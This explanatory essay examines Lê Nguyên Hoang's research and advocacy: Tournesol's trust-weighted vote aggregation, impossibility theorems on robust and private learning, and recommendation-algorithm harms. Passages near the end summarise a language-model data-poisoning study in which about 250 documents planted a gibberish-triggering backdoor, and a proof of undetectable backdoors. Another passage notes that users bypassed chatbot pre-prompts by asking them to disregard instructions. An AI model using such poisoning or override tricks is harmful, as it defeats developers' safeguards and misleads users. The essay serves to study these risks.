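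Many models lack monotonicity, even though it seems like an obvious property. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model scores each video as a weight times some feature, and the feature is 1 for video A and 2 for video B. If a user prefers A, training lowers the weight, because that is the only way to bring B's score below A's, but this lowers A's score too. Researchers have observed the same effect in language models trained on human comparisons, where the preferred answer can become less likely. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025), which Hoang co-wrote, proves that many such models still have a weaker property, local pairwise monotonicity.

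The 2023 model is monotone, but it gives a score of zero to every video the user has not compared. The 2025 work lets the model generalise to these videos and identifies a class of video descriptions that preserve monotonicity. One example is grouping videos by channel, so that a video's score is its channel's score plus a correction for that video. In simulations, this grouping greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. The proof covers only models that are linear in the description, so it does not extend to language models.

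### One comparison on Tournesol

Since September 2023, Tournesol has computed its scores with a six-step pipeline. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline and its settings. Suppose a new user publicly compares videos A and B and moves the slider halfway towards A.

1. **Trust.** The user has a trust of 1 after confirming an email address at a domain where it is hard to create many accounts, such as who.int. Anyone else needs vouches. A person who vouches passes on 80% of their own trust, divided by five plus the number of people they vouch for. A single vouch from a fully trusted user is therefore worth at most 0.8/6, or 0.13.
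2. **Voting rights.** A user's voting right on a video equals their trust, but less trusted users get a minimum. The extra rights this creates on a video cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of its raters' total trust. If ten fully trusted users and 100 unverified accounts rate a video publicly, the 100 accounts share 3 votes. Private comparisons count for half.
3. **Preference model.** The generalised Bradley-Terry model turns the user's comparison into about +0.86 for A and −0.86 for B.
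4. **Common scale.** An adapted Mehestan brings the user's scores to the scale of up to 100 calibration users, the most active ones with a trust of at least 0.1. The pipeline then raises all scores so that only about 15% of rated videos fall below zero, since people mostly rate videos they think are good.
5. **Aggregation.** For each video, a regularised 20th percentile combines the users' scores. One full vote can move the result by at most 0.1.
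6. **Final score.** The formula 100x/√(1 + x²) turns the result x into a number between −100 and 100.

At the aggregation step, our user can raise A's displayed score from 0 to at most 10. A video needs at least ten full votes to reach 71.

Tournesol uses the 20th percentile instead of the median because it wants to favour videos that nearly everyone finds good over videos that half the users love and the other half hate. As a result, about a fifth of the votes can hold a score down. In the example above, the 100 unverified accounts have 3 of 13 votes, or 23%, which is enough to do this, but the second defence, the limit on influence, keeps them from lowering x by more than 0.3.

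None of this makes Tournesol strategyproof. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the theorem behind their earlier algorithm "does not quite apply", partly because users compare videos instead of scoring them one by one. A user who wants to promote video A has to rank it above another video, and can choose which one. Allouah and colleagues also left Mehestan's strategyproofness as an open question.

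### Who votes and who sets the rules

Tournesol's browser extension shows its recommendations on YouTube's home page, even to people without an account. In September 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 active users, who had made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user and 11 per video, far from the thousands of voters in Mehestan's guarantee. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that most users are not active enough for the guarantee, and partly for that reason they introduced the calibration users. Their evidence that the full pipeline works comes from favourable comments by several active users and from simulations in which every user with a trusted email address is assumed to be honest.

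The voters are also self-selected. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues expected young, tech-savvy men to be overrepresented, and a few contributors had already supplied most of the ratings. They planned to give more weight to underrepresented groups, but voting rights in the 2024 pipeline depend only on trust and on whether a comparison is public. They respond to the problem of very active users by noting that each person's vote on a video has limited influence. That is a good answer for the aggregation step, but the most active users still set the common scale.

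The design's strongest defences are against fake accounts. The 2021 paper acknowledged that email checks cannot keep out every fake account and that they exclude most genuine contributors. Vouching and minimum voting rights were added later in response. The design is weakest for videos with few trusted raters. If only two fully trusted users have rated a video, a crowd of unverified accounts can get up to 2.2 votes and outvote them. Even then, the limit on influence prevents those accounts from shifting x by more than 0.22, or about 21 points on the displayed scale if the score would otherwise be zero.

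The Tournesol team sets the trust rules without a vote. In 2021, it chose the trusted email domains by hand. It also set the value of a vouch, the minimum voting rights and the preference for consensus. The team's main answer to criticism of this control is transparency. The code is open and anyone can download the public comparisons, so critics can recompute the scores under other rules, though only approximately, because private comparisons stay on Tournesol's server. Hoang and colleagues defend keeping these comparisons private as protection for users who might face retaliation, for instance for recommending a video that criticises their government or employer.

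## From the theorems to Science4All's message

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, Hoang and seven co-authors apply the theorems directly to AI safety, using the limits on robust averaging to argue that a large AI model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. The 2022 version was about "Very Large Foundation Models", according to *Outreach Activities*, a list of public work by co-author Rafaël Pinot. The 2023 revision also covers ChatGPT and calls for a halt to the large-scale deployment of such models.

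### Why accuracy and security conflict

The argument depends on where training data comes from, how much of it a model retains, and how much the people who produced it disagree.

Ordinary users write most of the training text because nobody else writes enough. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a billion people typing one page a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, a hundred times more than all books contain. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model, compared with 13% for books and 4% for Wikipedia. Some of those users are malicious, and one person can run many fake accounts.

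The most accurate models memorise much of their training data, and theoretical work suggests that they may have to. Memorising takes many parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a rough estimate based on the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses. If only 1% of them are essential for conversation, a model needs at least 10¹³ parameters.

Users also disagree, for example on how to complete the phrase "vaccines are", and collecting more text from each of them does not change that. The lower bound for robust averaging therefore applies, and it rises with the number of parameters if users' vectors get longer as models grow.

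El-Mhamdi and colleagues add a similar bound for privacy. Training is differentially private if removing any one user's data would barely change the resulting model. With N users and d parameters, this requirement adds a squared error of order d²/N², ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. They conclude that an accurate and private model needs far more users than parameters, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

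Both bounds are theorems about averages. The argument for extending them to large models is that training repeatedly averages gradients, so securing training is "very unlikely to be easier" than securing one average. The equivalence between learning and averaging agreement supports this, but only for methods that must work on every learning problem, so a particular language model could be easier to secure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also accept that the limit on robustness disappears when honest users share a data source, but they consider this unrealistic for most large models.

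### Fine-tuning, pre-prompts and a moratorium

Developers try to make models safer by training them further on a smaller, more reliable dataset (fine-tuning). El-Mhamdi and colleagues grant that this seems to reduce harm, but they think it guarantees little. A model can behave well in most settings and still produce disinformation when someone words a request unexpectedly, and testing cannot cover every wording. In a 2019 study they cite, YouTube searches for "Climate Change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "Climate Manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones.

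Their criticism of pre-prompting is harsher. A pre-prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, such as a description of how a good assistant behaves. Users got around these instructions by asking the chatbot to disregard them, and the models of 2023 could lose them altogether in a long conversation. In 2024, sellers on criminal forums began offering such tricks as a service, according to *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat report from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

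El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that regulators should presume that large models break the law, for example on data protection, until their developers prove otherwise, much as they treat aircraft and medicines. They also conclude that developers should stop deploying and selling large models at scale, along with any other high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied user data, which would include the big platforms' recommendation systems. They do not call for research to stop.

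The theorems alone don't justify either demand. They show that some error is unavoidable, but how much error is acceptable depends on the use. The case for presumed non-compliance rests more on the comparison with other industries and on how rarely outsiders have the data to prove a violation. The authors also have interests of their own. Three of the eight list the security company Calicarpa as an affiliation, and the paper recommends Tournesol, which Hoang co-founded, as a source of safer data.

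### The channel, the books and the talks

Science4All's videos on AI are largely about recommendation algorithms. According to *Science4All*, a short guide to the channel on the website of the Dutch institute Waag, the videos' core idea is that these algorithms optimise for engagement instead of truth or well-being, and that this choice causes predictable harm.

The books have the same emphasis. *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019) covers hate speech, conspiracy theories, political manipulation and anti-vaccine propaganda, as well as research on making AI "robustly beneficial". Hoang expected the channel's viewers to be the book's main readers. The publisher's summary of *La dictature des algorithmes* (Hoang and Fourquet, 2024) says that recommendation algorithms serve only to capture attention for profit, and that they cause isolation, compulsive use, mass harassment and political polarisation.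 Hoang has since co-written *Demain l'IA aux commandes* ("Tomorrow, AI in command"), which Télécom Paris lists among his books.

None of these social harms follows from a theorem about Byzantine participants. They are empirical claims, which need evidence from psychology and political science.

In his talks, Hoang stays closer to the mathematics but sometimes overstates it. In the abstract of *Security in machine learning*, a talk at a November 2022 conference (Carmin.tv, *FLAIM*, 2022), he says that impossibility theorems expose a fundamental vulnerability of "any learning system" under modest attacks. The heterogeneity theorem does not go that far, because it applies only when honest participants disagree. The current version of the survey he had co-written that year states this exception explicitly.

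### Why recommendation algorithms come first

Hoang's reasoning starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people want. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018), which he cites for a longer discussion of his view, splits the problem into five steps. One algorithm collects data, a second uses the data to infer the state of the world, and a third estimates how desirable the likely states are. A fourth turns these estimates into rewards, and a fifth learns to make decisions that earn the rewards.

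All the later steps depend on the data. If an attacker can poison the data, the system's estimate of what people want will be wrong, and it will pursue the attacker's goal as skilfully as it would have pursued the right one. The problem is worse when the system is more capable. Hoang can therefore treat security as part of alignment. El-Mhamdi and colleagues likewise describe alignment as fitting an AI's objective to the result of a vote between humans, and suggest that the field may above all lack a large, secure database of reliable human judgments.

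Recommendation algorithms come first because they already learn from the public and influence it on a huge scale. Hoang (2020) reported in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, that people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day and that recommendations accounted for 70% of this. Propagandists therefore have a strong incentive to manipulate these systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that far more money goes into disinformation than into quality information, so even a robustly designed model trained on web data could learn more from propaganda. If they are right about the spending, a robust aggregation rule would not solve the problem, since it protects only against a minority.

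Hoang considers this compatible with worrying about existential risk. In the same post, he called work on present systems "the most effective way to increase the probability of achieving long-term AGI alignment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. His reasons included that better recommendations could draw attention to long-term risks, that present-day problems make it easier to recruit scientists and politicians, and that present systems offer practice for later ones. In undated comments on the forum LessWrong, Hoang also argued that recommendations could add to existential risk more directly, because promoting videos that anger and radicalise people may increase international tensions and with them the risk of nuclear war. He conceded that this may not be the largest addition to existential risk, but thought it was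 already happening.

A commenter on the 2020 post objected that Hoang had shown the work to be plausibly useful, but not more useful than other work. Hoang replied that the effect of recommendation systems was very hard to quantify. He pointed to an experiment in which Facebook hid 10% of positive or negative posts from some users for a week, which changed the tone of what those users posted. This is evidence that feeds influence people, but it doesn't show how the work compares with other causes.

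### Did the research shape the message?

Hoang's account suggests that the research and the message developed together. In *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, he wrote that the post came out of years of thinking by a few people, mostly in Lausanne, and that *Le fabuleux chantier* was the culmination of that thinking. He added that they had started a research group at EPFL and planned a company, Calicarpa, to exploit the group's published results. By this account, concern about AI partly motivated the research, which in turn supported that concern.

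The message does borrow vocabulary from the research. In a forum comment under the username len.hoang.lnh, Hoang wrote that recommendation systems are particularly hard to align because they act in "Byzantine" environments, where creators adapt their videos to every change in the algorithm. This stretches the technical term, since most creators are chasing views, which is closer to strategic voting, and there may be no honest majority to outvote them. In the open problems at the end of the EPFL lecture slides, which carry the channel's social media handle, Hoang also replaces the honest majority with a strategic one. He finishes with collaborative governance and the question "Should this be banned?"

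Krum appeared eighteen months before the 2018 roadmap, so the idea of training despite liars was already available to Hoang. By February 2020, he was arguing that recommendation algorithms should come first. His most relevant theorems came later: the equivalence between learning and averaging agreement in 2021, the one between data poisoning and gradient attacks in 2022, and the result on dimensionality in 2024. These theorems may have strengthened his view, but they can't have been its origin. His doctoral work on mechanism design may be an older influence.

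### A squared error of one million

The survey's squared error of 10⁶, for 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, is only one millionth per parameter. Always answering zero could give a squared error as high as 10¹², so the bound allows a rule that removes all but a millionth of that error.

For a trillion parameters and a billion users, d²/N² in the privacy bound is also 10⁶, or one millionth per parameter. The conclusion that users must far outnumber parameters holds only if the *total* squared error has to be small. If the error only has to be small relative to the vectors, a billion users may be enough.

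If honest data points differ by about 1 in each parameter, sampling noise gives an average of m points a squared error of about 10¹²/m, or 10⁶ for a million points. One liar in a thousand can therefore add about as much error to an average as sampling noise does when there are only a million data points.

The comparison understates the danger because sampling noise changes from round to round and partly cancels out, while liars can push in the same direction every time. They can also concentrate the error on a few subjects instead of spreading it over all the parameters. Whether an error is harmful depends on how much it changes the model's answers, which the bound doesn't measure.

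### Poisoning language models in practice

Experiments can directly measure how a model's answers change. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough, and ANSSI notes in its summary of the result that this number stayed stable whatever the size of the training data.

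This is stronger support for Hoang's warning than the figure of 10⁶. If the necessary number of documents stays fixed while the training data grow, the necessary *share* shrinks, so adding more honest data gives no protection. The heterogeneity bound does not predict this, because its guaranteed error depends on the share of liars and, for a fixed level of disagreement, falls towards zero as that share does. The experiment shows a different weakness, in models trained without a robust aggregation rule.

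The damage was also narrow, since gibberish after a rare phrase leaves the model's other answers almost unchanged. Changing what a model tells everyone about vaccines, or what goal it pursues, could take far more poisoned data, because unpoisoned documents on the same subject would counteract it.

By February 2026, ANSSI had received no report of a poisoning incident, although it considered the risk real. The lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, since a backdoor of this kind has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that would take an exponential number of queries to expose. The proof concerns a dishonest developer, though, not a dishonest user. ANSSI also warns that false information can reach training data without any attack, as misleading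 AI-generated text spreads across the web.

### Harm without an attacker

An AI can do harm even if nobody has tampered with its data. Its developers may give it a bad objective, or it may learn a goal they did not intend. Robust training does not help in these cases, because its theorems compare the trained model with the one that the honest participants' data alone would have produced. If that model is harmful, a perfectly robust system reproduces the harm.

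Hoang's main example is YouTube's algorithm, which he says recommends addictive and angering videos because people who clicked on similar ones stayed longer. The clicks are genuine, so the fault is in the algorithm's objective. Training that lacks monotonicity can also go wrong when every comparison is honest. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed incidents caused by their own agents rather than by outside attackers.

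El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call the Byzantine model too optimistic because honest users also write hate speech and misinformation, and because popular content crowds out "mute news", their term for important subjects that get too little coverage. They also describe fitting a model to past data as a political choice that favours the status quo.

In his forum comments, len.hoang.lnh also accepts the premise. He appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's capability is independent of its goal, and argues that anyone who fears a powerful AI with the wrong goal should fear recommendation algorithms too. He adds that these may be even harder to align than AGI, because people have to specify the right objective without an AGI to help them. This argument supports working on recommendation systems, but it makes the choice of objective at least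 as central as security.

Others who take recommendation systems seriously doubt that they should be a priority. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon identify resistance to manipulation as a technical problem that recommendation systems share with AGI safety. They think the most serious objection to their own case is that companies will align recommendation systems anyway, so other problems need the effort more. *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs*, a post written with comments from Hoang, suggests work on these systems as a viable option for people who expect advanced AI to take more than ten years, but the case is weaker for those who expect it sooner.

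The best defence of Hoang's position is that correcting a bad objective also requires human judgments, which attackers can falsify too. How serious this threat is depends on who supplies the judgments. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose certifying data providers, which would make fake accounts much less useful. A company that collects judgments only from people it has hired is even less vulnerable to fake accounts, but everyone else then has no say in what the AI should do.
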